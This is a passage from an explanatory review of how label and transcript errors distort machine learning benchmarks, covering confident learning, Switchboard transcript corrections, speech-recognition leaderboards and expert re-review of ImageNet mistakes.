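4. Scale each row of the table to match the number of items with that label, then divide by the total number of items. The shares off the diagonal, where the given label and the likely class differ, add up to the estimate of η.
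5. Flag the items off the diagonal for review, or rank all items by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, and flag as many as the estimate implies.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". If an image is labelled "fox" but the model gives a probability of 0.1 for fox and 0.85 for dog, it goes into the table as a dog labelled "fox". Separate thresholds are useful because models are more confident about some classes than others.

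To test the method, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang changed 20% or 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The standard version of the method found 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 78% of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. Real errors are harder to find, and in a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet training images, only 58% had a real problem. Some of these had a wrong label, but others showed several objects or belonged to overlapping categories such as "tub" and "bathtub". The other 42% were false alarms, so the number of flagged images is a poor estimate of the number of wrong labels until people have checked the images.

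The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a blurred leopard is assumed to be no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. The method also relies on a model trained mostly on correct labels. On RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach found that the model learned the wrong labeling conventions and was confident in them, so it did not flag labels that followed them.

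### Wrong labels in ten test sets

The best-known use of confident learning is Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's (2021) audit of ten popular test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item selected for checking, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels they reviewed.

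| Test set | Contents | Items | Wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound recordings | 20,371 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 9,996,437 | 3.90% |
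| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 50,426,266 | 10.12% |

Northcutt and his co-authors estimated that label errors averaged 3.3% across the test sets they studied and made up 6% of ImageNet's. These are minimum figures because the crowdworkers saw only items flagged as possible errors. Experts later reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, and found problems with 41% of the flagged and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since about 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and his co-authors raised their ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%.

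Much of that increase comes from images where the given label and another label were both right. If we count only images where the given label didn't apply, the experts' results imply an η of about 9%. This is much closer to the lower of the two relabelling estimates, 11.1%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the images whose labels the workers had replaced. On those images, NASNet-Large fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned more of the patterns in the wrong labels. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of images with replaced labels rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

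The selection of these images may explain part of the reversal. ResNet-50 produced the flags, and the subset contains only images where the workers preferred its answer to the original label, which favours ResNet-50 and models like it. ResNet-50 rose to second place, and ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the same design, so the reversal is weaker evidence against large models than it looks.

Wrong labels can also change an overall ranking. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined tests in which systems turn questions into database queries. On a subset of one benchmark, the systems' rankings before and after correction were only weakly correlated.

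### Why checking only the misses is not enough

It is tempting to review only the items that a system got "wrong", since near the ceiling there are few of them. But this can never find a wrong label that the system matched. Suppose a test has 10,000 items, of which 500 have wrong labels, and a system scores 94%:

| System and label | Items | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,250 | Correct |
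| System right, label wrong | 300 | Wrong |
| System wrong, label right | 250 | Wrong |
| Both wrong, different answers | 50 | Wrong |
| Both wrong, same answer | 150 | Correct |

A reviewer who checks only the 600 answers marked wrong finds 350 bad labels and changes 300 of the answers to correct. The reviewer then estimates η at 3.5% and the system's accuracy at 97%. The true values are 5% and 95.5%, because the reviewer never checks the 150 wrong answers that match bad labels and so count as correct. This kind of audit can raise a score but never lower it, so applying it only to the newest system can show progress that did not happen.

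Checking only the images a model misses can greatly underestimate label error. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ResNet-50 misses about a quarter of the ImageNet images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. That amounts to 7% of all images, but the full relabelling found wrong labels on 11.1%, so checking only the misses would leave more than a third of the wrong labels undiscovered. On RVL-CDIP, the leading system misses 1.2% of pages, so reviewing its misses could find label errors on at most 1.2% of pages, compared with the full 9%.

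Medical researchers call the same shortcut discrepancy analysis. They use a further test to decide cases where a new test and an imperfect reference test disagree about a patient, but they accept every case where the first two tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts generally advise against this because it gives biased estimates.

Reviewing a random sample of the "correct" answers as well partly solves this problem. In the example, a sample of 1,000 from the 9,400 would contain about 16 lucky matches. Scaling up gives an estimate of 150, plus or minus about 70, which puts the system's true error within 0.7 points of the estimate. Reviewers should check the sample without seeing the system's answer or the original label, so that neither influences them.

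### A Tamil speech dataset with room to improve

A rough estimate is sometimes enough to rule out the labels as the main limit. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) presents a dataset of 18,485 pauses from 116 real calls, built for automated telephone assistants that must decide at each pause whether a Tamil speaker has finished or is still thinking. The best model classified 86.1% of the 4,168 test clips correctly.

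The first labels came from simple rules, which marked a turn complete if the other person began to speak and incomplete if the pause fell inside a segment of the transcript. Santhoshkumar checked the rules against one listener, who judged 197 clips without seeing the labels. The listener agreed with 95.9% of the "complete" labels but only 44.4% of the "incomplete" ones. Many speakers had finished one sentence and then started another. The rule labelled these turns incomplete because the speaker went on, but the model was meant to detect whether the utterance was complete.

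Gemini 3.7 Flash, an AI model that accepts audio, then relabelled the clips. Its labels matched the listener's on 97.5% of the 197. To estimate label accuracy for the test set, Santhoshkumar split the set by whether the other speaker's behaviour and the transcript pointed to the same answer. Estimated label accuracy was 99.3% for the 62.3% of clips where they did, and 93.5% for the other 37.7%. The weighted average is 97.1%, so η is about 2.9%.

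With only two classes, the model's answer and the label always match when both are wrong, so the formula for the true error becomes e = (E − η)/(1 − 2η). The observed error of 13.9% then implies a true error of about 11.6%. If model errors and label errors may not be independent, the true error is between 11.0% and 16.8%. Even at 11.0%, most of the observed errors would be the model's own mistakes.

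The estimate of 97.1% is uncertain because it rests on 197 clips and one listener, who heard each clip once. All seven AI models that Santhoshkumar tried as labellers labelled three clips differently from the listener, and a second hearing showed that the models were right. But the conclusion holds even if the estimate is far off. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the model would still have a true error of at least 3.9%. The labels would have to be wrong nearly five times as often as estimated to account for all the model's errors.

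The training results support this reading. Enlarging the audio encoder, the part of the model that processes sound, raised accuracy by 2.9 points, well above the 0.9-point spread between identical training runs. The model with the larger encoder was also still improving as Santhoshkumar added training data.

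## Speech recognition: what corrected transcripts revealed

Transcribing telephone conversations has long been one of the hardest tasks in speech recognition, and in 2016 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system did it as well as people do. They used a test from an evaluation that NIST, the US standards institute, ran in 2000. The test has two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

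### Two measurements of human performance

Researchers had often quoted a human error rate of 4% for transcribing phone conversations, but its only source was a personal communication. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) took a new measurement by adding the test recordings, without comment, to a commercial transcription company's weekly batch of work. One person transcribed each clip, and a second listened again and corrected mistakes. Like the speech recognition system, the transcribers heard short clips of one side of the call, which separated the voices but removed much of the context.

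The transcribers had a word error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the system. The system's lead on Switchboard amounts to about 20 words in 21,000. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), Stolcke and Droppo, who had both worked on the system, found no statistically significant difference between it and the transcribers. They also disclosed that the team had improved the transcribers' score by adjusting the human transcripts to NIST's conventions through trial and error.

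IBM then commissioned its own measurement and got better results from people, as Saon and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, reported:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's other two transcribers | 5.2% and 5.6% | 7.6% and 7.8% |
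| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's procedure was much more thorough. The transcription company knew about the experiment, picked people with a good record and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three of them transcribed everything independently, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a fourth checked their work. According to Stolcke and Droppo, the transcribers could also listen to the whole conversation, which may explain why the CallHome results improved so much. IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer words there than Microsoft's had.

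IBM reported the result of whichever of its three transcribers had the lowest WER on the test itself, which makes human accuracy look slightly better than it is. But all three did better than Microsoft's transcribers on both parts of the test. On Switchboard, the error rate of IBM's system was between those of the best and worst of the three. On CallHome, the system made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber.

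Microsoft had shown parity with routine commercial transcription, but IBM's result ruled out parity with careful transcription, at least on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo called human accuracy "a moving target", since more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would do better. Both companies scored people and machines against the same NIST transcripts, so where a transcript was wrong, a person who heard the call correctly was charged with an error.

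### Correcting the Switchboard transcripts

By 2022 the best published WER on Switchboard was 4.3%, well below that of IBM's best human transcriber. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) commissioned a professional linguist to check the transcripts against the audio. The linguist could consult transcripts from four commercial human transcription services but saw no machine output, so it could not influence the corrections.

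Most of the changes restored contractions. NIST's test set came with a script that converted the original transcripts for scoring and expanded every contraction, so "I'm" became "I am" in the reference. The linguist listened to each case and wrote down the form the speaker had used, choosing the contraction when it was impossible to tell.

The official scoring software also expanded contractions in both the reference and the system's output. It could therefore count two errors when a system misheard the single spoken word "I'm". Faria and colleagues changed this rule so that a contraction could count as one word or two, depending on which matched.

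They then rescored several systems, adding one change at a time. The table shows three of them: a baseline built with the free toolkit Kaldi, Amazon's commercial service, and the IBM research system that held the record.

| Scoring, with each change added to those above | Kaldi baseline | Amazon | IBM research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts and rules | 10.18% | 8.25% | 4.63% |
| Newer lists of equivalent spellings | 9.92% | 8.05% | 4.39% |
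| Corrected transcripts | 8.15% | 5.65% | 2.72% |
| Contractions count as one word or two | 8.07% | 5.51% | 2.63% |
| Hesitations such as "um" removed from system output | 7.86% | 5.28% | 2.45% |
| "Uh-huh" and similar replies optional, and removed from output | 6.48% | 5.08% | 2.37% |
| Each side of a call aligned as a single piece | 6.43% | 5.01% | 2.30% |

The corrected transcripts account for the largest drop in every column. Faria and colleagues give a single figure for all the linguist's changes, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from contractions and how much from words the original transcribers misheard.

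The later changes are more debatable, because some of them forgive real mistakes. Stolcke and Droppo found that the most common substitution by Microsoft's system was to write a reply such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had hesitated with "uh". It did this 29 times on Switchboard, while the human transcribers did it 4 times. Speakers use "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. Rules that remove both from the output hide an error that the system makes much more often than people do. The effect of correcting the transcripts is therefore better evidence about the old benchmark than the final figure of 2.30%.

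### What the old transcripts had hidden

Faria and colleagues tested six systems, and correcting the transcripts lowered each system's word error rate by 1.7 to 2.4 points. The baseline improved by 1.8 points and the best system by 1.7, so the gap between them stayed at about 5.5 points. But the baseline made 2.3 times as many errors as the best system when scored against the old transcripts, and 3.0 times as many when scored against the corrected ones.

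Wrong references had added a similar number of errors to both scores, but these made up a much larger share of the better system's total. Correcting the references removed about 38% of the IBM system's apparent errors and 18% of the baseline's. The old benchmark had ranked the two systems correctly but understated how much more accurate the IBM system was.

The same effect can make progress look slower than it is. The published error rate fell 26%, from Microsoft's 5.8% in 2016 to the record of 4.3%. If the old transcripts added 1.7 points to both scores, the true rate fell from 4.1% to 2.6%, a drop of 37%. But nobody rescored the 2016 system, so its 1.7 points are an assumption. If the transcripts added 2.4 points to its score, as they did to Amazon's, the true drop was only about 24%. To measure progress, researchers need to keep the old system's output and rescore it against the corrected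 transcripts.

When two systems had similar scores, a change in scoring could reverse their order. Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial services were never more than 0.7 points apart, and they swapped places three times. Amazon was ahead under the original rules, Microsoft under the newer spelling lists, Amazon again with the corrected transcripts, and Microsoft again once replies such as "uh-huh" became optional.

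Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from human services. The two that labelled the speakers charged $1.25 and $2.75 per minute and had error rates of 4.84% and 4.33%. Microsoft's commercial system fell between them at 4.50%, and IBM's research system made about half as many errors as the better service. The linguist had consulted the human transcripts while correcting the references, which if anything gave people an advantage. Two other services, which did not label speakers, had error rates of 11.7% and 13.0%. But to score them, the researchers had to merge both sides of each call, which may have misplaced words where people talked over each other.

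Human transcribers lose points mostly by leaving out words, many of which, such as stuttered repetitions, carry little meaning. Faria and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of words in a transcript that are correct, which ignores omissions. All four commercial human services scored between 97.2% and 97.5%. The best commercial system working from whole recordings scored 96.4%. IBM's research system scored 98.1%, which put it ahead of the human services on this test even by the measure that suited them best.

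### Advantages that corrected transcripts do not remove

NIST's test divides each call into utterances, and IBM's research system was given these divisions, as the test allows. In normal use, a system has to find them itself, and most of Faria and colleagues' results for commercial services came from whole five-minute recordings. When they supplied the divisions, Amazon's error rate fell from 5.01% to 4.29% and Google's from 6.42% to 5.09%. The baseline's fell to 5.94%, which is 2.6 times the IBM system's rate, compared with 2.8 times in the table's last row.

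The test also overlaps with the training data. Saon and colleagues noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the recordings that developers use for training, some of them in as many as eight other conversations. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this overlap had helped Microsoft's system. Its error rate averaged 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had never trained on any of these voices, showed a similar gap, at 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. Four speakers are too few to rule out a modest benefit from familiar voices.

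Developers had also used the same test for many years to choose their systems' settings, and the team behind the 4.3% record acknowledged doing so. Such tuning can lower errors on the test without improving recognition of other speech. To check for this, Saon and colleagues also tried their 2017 models on four sets of telephone calls that had been out of use for more than a decade. Improvements to one type of model cut its errors by 10% on Switchboard and by 8% to 12% on the four older sets. But the improved model still had an error rate of about 10% on those sets, compared with 7.2% on Switchboard. Switchboard results therefore reflected the direction of progress fairly well but overstated how well systems handled telephone calls in general.

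### When two transcripts are both right

A linguist can fix a misheard word, but some disagreements over a transcript have no right answer. If a person who stutters says "I I want the b- blue one", a speech therapist needs every repetition, while someone dictating a message wants "I want the blue one". A verbatim transcript records the sounds the speaker made, and an intended transcript records the message without repetitions and false starts.

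Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 speech recognition models against both intended and verbatim transcripts of 3,430 clips of people who stutter. The choice of transcript reversed the order of two NVIDIA models. Canary-1B-v2 was the best of the 11 on intended transcripts, with an error rate of 13.9%, but its error rate on verbatim transcripts was 22.0%. The other model was best on verbatim transcripts, with 17.2%, and fifth on intended ones, with 27.4%.

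The reason seems to be how the models produce text. Canary predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced, so it tends to smooth a broken phrase into a fluent one. The other model relies more on the sound at each moment and keeps more of the repetitions. Toyin and colleagues found the same tendency among NVIDIA models trained on largely the same data, so differences in data are a less likely explanation. A developer who switched from one design to the other could appear to make great progress or to fall behind, depending on which transcripts the benchmark used.

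The effect is just as large for a single system. In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026) used about nine hours of interviews with 59 people, 30 of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Trained annotators transcribed the interviews in three ways: verbatim, cleaned up for reading, and in a legal style that keeps hesitations and hedges but tidies up slips. The same output from one model by the transcription company Rev AI had an error rate of 9.8% against the verbatim transcripts, 10.5% against the legal ones and 17.4% against the clean ones.

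When the model's output was scored against the clean transcripts instead of the verbatim ones, insertions rose from 2.2% to 12.3% because the model wrote down the "um"s and false starts that the clean transcripts left out. Deletions and substitutions both fell slightly, so insertions account for more than the whole difference between the two scores. Even a flawless verbatim transcript of these interviews would therefore have an error rate of roughly 10% against the clean references. That is the measurement ceiling for a system designed to write down everything, although neither set of transcripts is wrong.

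Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the range, here 9.8% to 17.4%, instead of a single score. This is sensible when a system's purpose is unknown, but if it is known, a benchmark whose transcription convention matches that purpose is more informative. Their comparison of companies needs some caution, since annotators following Rev AI's guidelines wrote the references and Rev AI's models had the lowest error rates.

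Transcribers disagree even when they work carefully and follow the same convention. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work on telephone calls in which very careful transcribers differed from each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick transcribers on 9.6%. More detailed rules would reduce the disagreement, but as Stolcke and Droppo point out, transcribers who agree because of a rule have not necessarily understood the speech any better.

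### Scores at the end of 2026

The best systems now make about one error per hundred words on clear, read speech. The table shows Open ASR Leaderboard results for two models of different sizes, as listed in *ARK-ASR-3B*, Edge0's documentation for the larger model. That model led the English ranking in mid-2026.

| Test set | Type of speech | Smaller model | Larger model | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
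| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 1.53% | 1.03% | 33% |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 3.51% | 2.35% | 33% |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 2.63% | 2.46% | 6% |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 6.31% | 5.47% | 13% |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 8.00% | 6.98% | 13% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' earnings calls | 9.77% | 8.23% | 16% |
| AMI | Meetings | 10.02% | 8.79% | 12% |

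The larger model makes a third fewer errors on audiobooks but only 6% to 16% fewer on everything else. Progress may be harder on spontaneous speech, but faulty transcripts would produce the same pattern.

There is direct evidence of faulty transcripts in two of these test sets. For *AA-WER v2.0* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis corrected the transcripts of about two hours of speech each from VoxPopuli and Earnings22. One parliamentary transcript left out a speaker's opening "Thank you", and another had "third counties" for "third countries". The corrections lowered the models' average error rate by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22. The firm dropped AMI because its transcripts had so many errors that correcting them would have required many judgement calls.

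These averages can be used to roughly correct the table. Subtracting 3.5 points from both VoxPopuli scores leaves 2.8% and 2.0%, a reduction of 30%. Subtracting 5.6 points from both Earnings22 scores leaves 4.2% and 2.6%, a reduction of 37%. Both reductions are close to the 33% on LibriSpeech, so the larger model may make about a third fewer errors on all three kinds of speech, with faulty transcripts hiding more than half of this relative improvement on VoxPopuli and Earnings22. This is only an estimate, because Artificial Analysis tested other models, used its own selection of recordings and may have normalized the text differently.

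Correcting the transcripts lowered some models' error rates and raised others. On VoxPopuli, Rev AI's error rate fell by 5.4 points, while Google Chirp 2's rose by 1.4, as would be expected if Chirp 2 had learned some of the patterns in the original transcripts. These differences are large compared with the spread at the top of the leaderboard. In the March 2026 ranking by Srivastav and colleagues, which used the uncorrected transcripts, 0.6 points separated the first model from the tenth.

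Artificial Analysis built its index from the corrected recordings and a new, unpublished set of 469 clips in which people read out requests they might make to a voice assistant. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, seventh in the March ranking by Srivastav and colleagues, came first on this index in February with an error rate of 2.3%. By September the best score was 1.7%, from a model by the Chinese company StepFun, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). A drop of about a quarter in seven months does not look like a capability plateau. But six earnings calls make up a quarter of the index, so differences much smaller than this could be due to one or two recordings.

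Scores on the Open ASR Leaderboard also keep improving, but changes in its contents make the trend hard to read. The best average in March was 5.42%, from Cohere's Transcribe, over eight English test sets. Edge0 reports 5.04% for its larger model, but over seven sets, without the recorded talks of TED-LIUM. In December, *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reported 4.39% for Cohere's new model, which ranked third behind two commercial services, and 6.26% for the old one. The old model's error rate most likely rose because the maintainers' changes to the test sets had made the leaderboard harder.

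Comparing the best score in March with Transcribe 2's score in December suggests that errors fell by 19%, but on the same tests, Cohere's new model makes 30% fewer errors than its old one. A chart of the leaderboard's best average would therefore understate the improvement, and if the tests became a little harder still, the chart could show a plateau while the models were getting better.

### Speech that systems still get wrong

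Error rates remain much higher on long recordings, in which people hesitate, take turns and interrupt each other. On the leaderboard's long-form test, which covers interviews, earnings calls and talks, the lowest average error rate in March was 7.32%, and the best model with downloadable weights had 9.73%. Transcription conventions account for part of this. Most of the reference transcripts keep repetitions and false starts. Srivastav and colleagues remove fillers such as "um" before scoring, but a system that leaves out a repeated phrase can still lose points.

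The leaderboard's maintainers have concluded that their older tests cover too narrow a range of speech. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes scripted American speech as "often saturated" and introduces private recordings of conversations and of other accents. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents in November. In December the maintainers added 300 workplace clips full of file paths, phone numbers and similar details. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports error rates near 10% on these clips for two widely used models, though neither was among the most accurate available.

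For people with speech or language disorders, the gap is too wide for transcription conventions to explain. In the aphasia interviews, with each group scored under the convention most favourable to it, the Rev AI model had an error rate of 4.0% for speakers without aphasia and 17.5% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short, effortful phrases. With the clean transcripts, the rates were 8.8% and 30.4%. The choice of convention changes the size of the gap, but the error rate for speakers with non-fluent aphasia is over three times as high under all three conventions.

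Young children's speech is harder still to recognize. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents an open model trained on a large new collection of children's speech. The model's error rate is 5% for speakers aged 12 and over, about 10% for those aged 5 to 11, and 31% for three- and four-year-olds. It makes roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. DrivenData built it by running a public competition and retraining the winning methods on more recordings, so a shortage of suitable training data probably limited the earlier models.

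## Image classification: reviewing the remaining mistakes

Many photographs have several correct labels, unlike most spoken words, which have one correct transcription. ImageNet accepts only one label per picture because of how its makers collected the images. They searched the internet for pictures of a category, such as "hammer", and asked people whether each picture showed one. If it did, "hammer" became the only correct answer, whatever else was in the picture.

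*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes other problems with the labels. Some labels look right until one sees the alternatives. For example, annotators accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Some categories are practically identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so even a perfect classifier would have to guess which one the label uses.

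In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found an accidental test of how arbitrary ImageNet's labels can be. The training data contained exact copies of 797 test images, each with a different label from the test image, apparently because ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates only within each category. A large classifier trained without these copies matched the test label on 45% of the 797 images. On the 320 images for which experts had already listed the valid labels, it gave a valid answer 94% of the time.

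When a classifier names a second object in a picture, it might only be guessing from the scene, for example by naming a desk because keyboards are often on desks. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) by placing two to nine randomly chosen cut-outs from ImageNet pictures on a black background. Classifiers trained with one label per image could still recognize several objects, so guessing from the scene can't be the whole explanation.

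### The ReaL labels

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 test images and called the result Reassessed Labels, or ReaL. They worked in four steps:

1. Nineteen models proposed labels for each image. Using 256 images that five experts had labelled, the researchers picked six models whose proposals covered 97% of the experts' labels.
2. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. This settled about half of the images without any human review.
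3. For each remaining image, five crowdworkers looked at up to eight proposed labels side by side and answered yes, no or maybe to each.
4. A statistical model combined the answers, giving more weight to reliable workers. For animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify, the original label counted as a sixth vote.

This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images, which ended up with no label. An answer counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any of the image's labels.

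Progress on the original labels carried over only partly to ReaL. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues compared, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The model Noisy Student beat BiT-L by 0.8 points on the original labels, but both scored 90.5% on ReaL. BiT-L had an advantage on ReaL because it was one of the six models whose proposals the crowdworkers judged.

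The best models had learned which of several objects in a picture ImageNet tends to label. For example, most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking a valid label at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the top models matched it 71% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues then showed people the models' supposed mistakes, together with the official label and example pictures of the categories. The raters classified each answer as a clear mistake, not a mistake or undecidable. Clear mistakes became less common under both sets of labels as the models' accuracy rose, so the models really were improving. But the raters found that many supposed mistakes were correct, especially under the original labels. ReaL removed more than half of these labelling errors. The undecidable cases often involved similar categories that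 only an expert could tell apart.

Bad labels can also cause a real plateau, because the training images have the same faults. When Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, for ten times as long as usual, its ReaL accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. They removed the tenth of the training images whose labels conflicted with a stronger model's predictions, and changed the training method to allow several labels per image. With these changes, the same long training raised accuracy to 84.1%. Someone who used only the original training data could easily have concluded that ResNet-50 had reached its limit.

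### An expert panel checks every mistake

Crowdworkers struggle with the hardest images, so Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the remaining mistakes themselves, as a panel of five. They used 20,000 test images. A group led by Vaishaal Shankar had listed the valid labels for these images in 2020 by judging the answers of about 70 models. The panel mainly reviewed the mistakes of ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion parameters that scored 89.5% on the original labels. On the 20,000 images, it gave 676 answers that were not on the lists of valid labels.

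Shankar's group had never seen 221 of these answers. Each of the five reviewers judged all 221, using a labelling guide, other pictures from the same category and image searches. When ViT-3B called a plain yellow car a taxi, the reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that taxis there looked the same. They discussed every answer they disagreed on, and sometimes one reviewer had noticed evidence that the other four had missed. They then took a majority vote, with ties counting as unclear.

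The panel decided that 140 of the 221 new answers were correct or that the label was at fault. It then reviewed the remaining 536 supposed mistakes again and overturned another 158. In all, 298 of the 676 supposed mistakes (44%) were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label. The figure was 47% in a sample of 100 supposed mistakes on ImageNetV2, a later replication of the test.

The panel sorted the 378 confirmed mistakes into four categories:

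| Category | Example | Share of confirmed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar categories | "Sundial" for a wall clock | 64.0% |
| Choosing the nearest category for an object that has none in ImageNet | "Hamster" for a chinchilla | 14.3% |
| Being misled by the surroundings | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor but no computer | 13.8% |
| Failing on an unusual example of a category | "Hamper" for a stove | 7.9% |

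It also rated how serious each mistake was. A mistake was major if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, was minor. About 40% of the confirmed mistakes were major.

The reviewers knew which answer came from the model and how confident the model had been, which may have made them more willing to accept its answer. They also acknowledge that they missed wrong labels that the models matched, because they checked only answers that disagreed with the labels.

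### A ceiling and real errors in one score

ViT-3B's 676 supposed mistakes amount to an error rate of 3.4% on the 20,000 images. (The published figure is 3.7%, probably because this kind of accuracy is normally averaged over categories.) The panel's findings divide the 3.4% as follows:

| Panel's verdict | Images | Share of supposed mistakes | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unclear or faulty label | 298 | 44% | 1.5% |
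| Minor mistake | 223 | 33% | 1.1% |
| Major mistake | 155 | 23% | 0.8% |
| Total | 676 | 100% | 3.4% |

If a flawless classifier's correct answers were marked wrong as often as ViT-3B's were, it would score about 98.5%, which would be the measurement ceiling. ViT-3B scored 96.6%, so the test was close to saturation. But 155 of the model's mistakes would be obvious to an informed person, and correcting them all would have raised its score by only 0.8 points. A score near the ceiling is therefore not evidence that only trivial errors remain.

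The panel also reviewed a stronger classifier, Greedy Soups, and found that it improved on ViT-3B by more than the scores had indicated. On the original labels, Greedy Soups made 13% fewer errors than ViT-3B. On the expert lists, updated after the review of ViT-3B, it had 341 supposed mistakes against ViT-3B's 378, or 10% fewer. It had corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes and made 170 new ones, a difference that is barely significant under McNemar's test. But the panel had not seen 198 of the 341 answers before, and it found that 92 of these were correct or had a faulty label. That left 249 mistakes, 34% fewer than ViT-3B. Major mistakes fell from 155 to about 89.

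Both classifiers had also passed the human baseline. On 1,000 images that Shankar's group had given to human experts, the best person scored 97.4%, ViT-3B 97.8% and Greedy Soups 98.6%. That person did much worse than the models on animals and other organisms but slightly better than both on objects, scoring 99.0% against 98.8% for Greedy Soups.

### ImageNet-Major

Vasudevan and colleagues built a small test called ImageNet-Major from the worst mistakes. They ran three other strong models, trained in different ways, on the 155 images where ViT-3B had made a major mistake. They kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake, and tried to list every valid label for each. A good classifier should be able to get all 68 right.

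The four models used for the selection naturally did badly, getting between 0 and 24 answers right. The best of four other recent models, a version of Google's CoCa, got 42 right, or 62%, compared with 91.0% on the original ImageNet labels. These results date from 2022, before today's multimodal language models.

With only 68 images, the margin of error on CoCa's score is about 12 points either way, so the test can detect large improvements but can't rank similar models. The test also distorts comparisons with older systems, because it consists of images on which strong models fail. Most of the older classifiers, going back to AlexNet in 2012, got between 10 and 25 images right, about as many as Greedy Soups, which got 19.

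Choosing images because classifiers fail on them is risky without a careful review of the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined the 1,892 ImageNet images for which none of 66 classifiers gave the labelled answer. Among those with a clear verdict from the 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Of the 1,892 images, 204 (11%) had a correct label and a single object. These 204 are better evidence of a weakness shared by the classifiers than the full set.

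*Hard or Mislabeled?* also built a larger set of verified hard images. It took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the classifiers missed and kept the 444 that, according to two separate relabellings, show only the labelled category. Another 36 models, not used to select the images, averaged 22% accuracy on the full set and 44% on the verified one, so they still failed on more than half of the verified images.

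### Sorting the errors of 962 models

An expert panel can't review hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced it with software that tries a series of explanations for each error, starting with the most forgivable, and stops at the first that fits:

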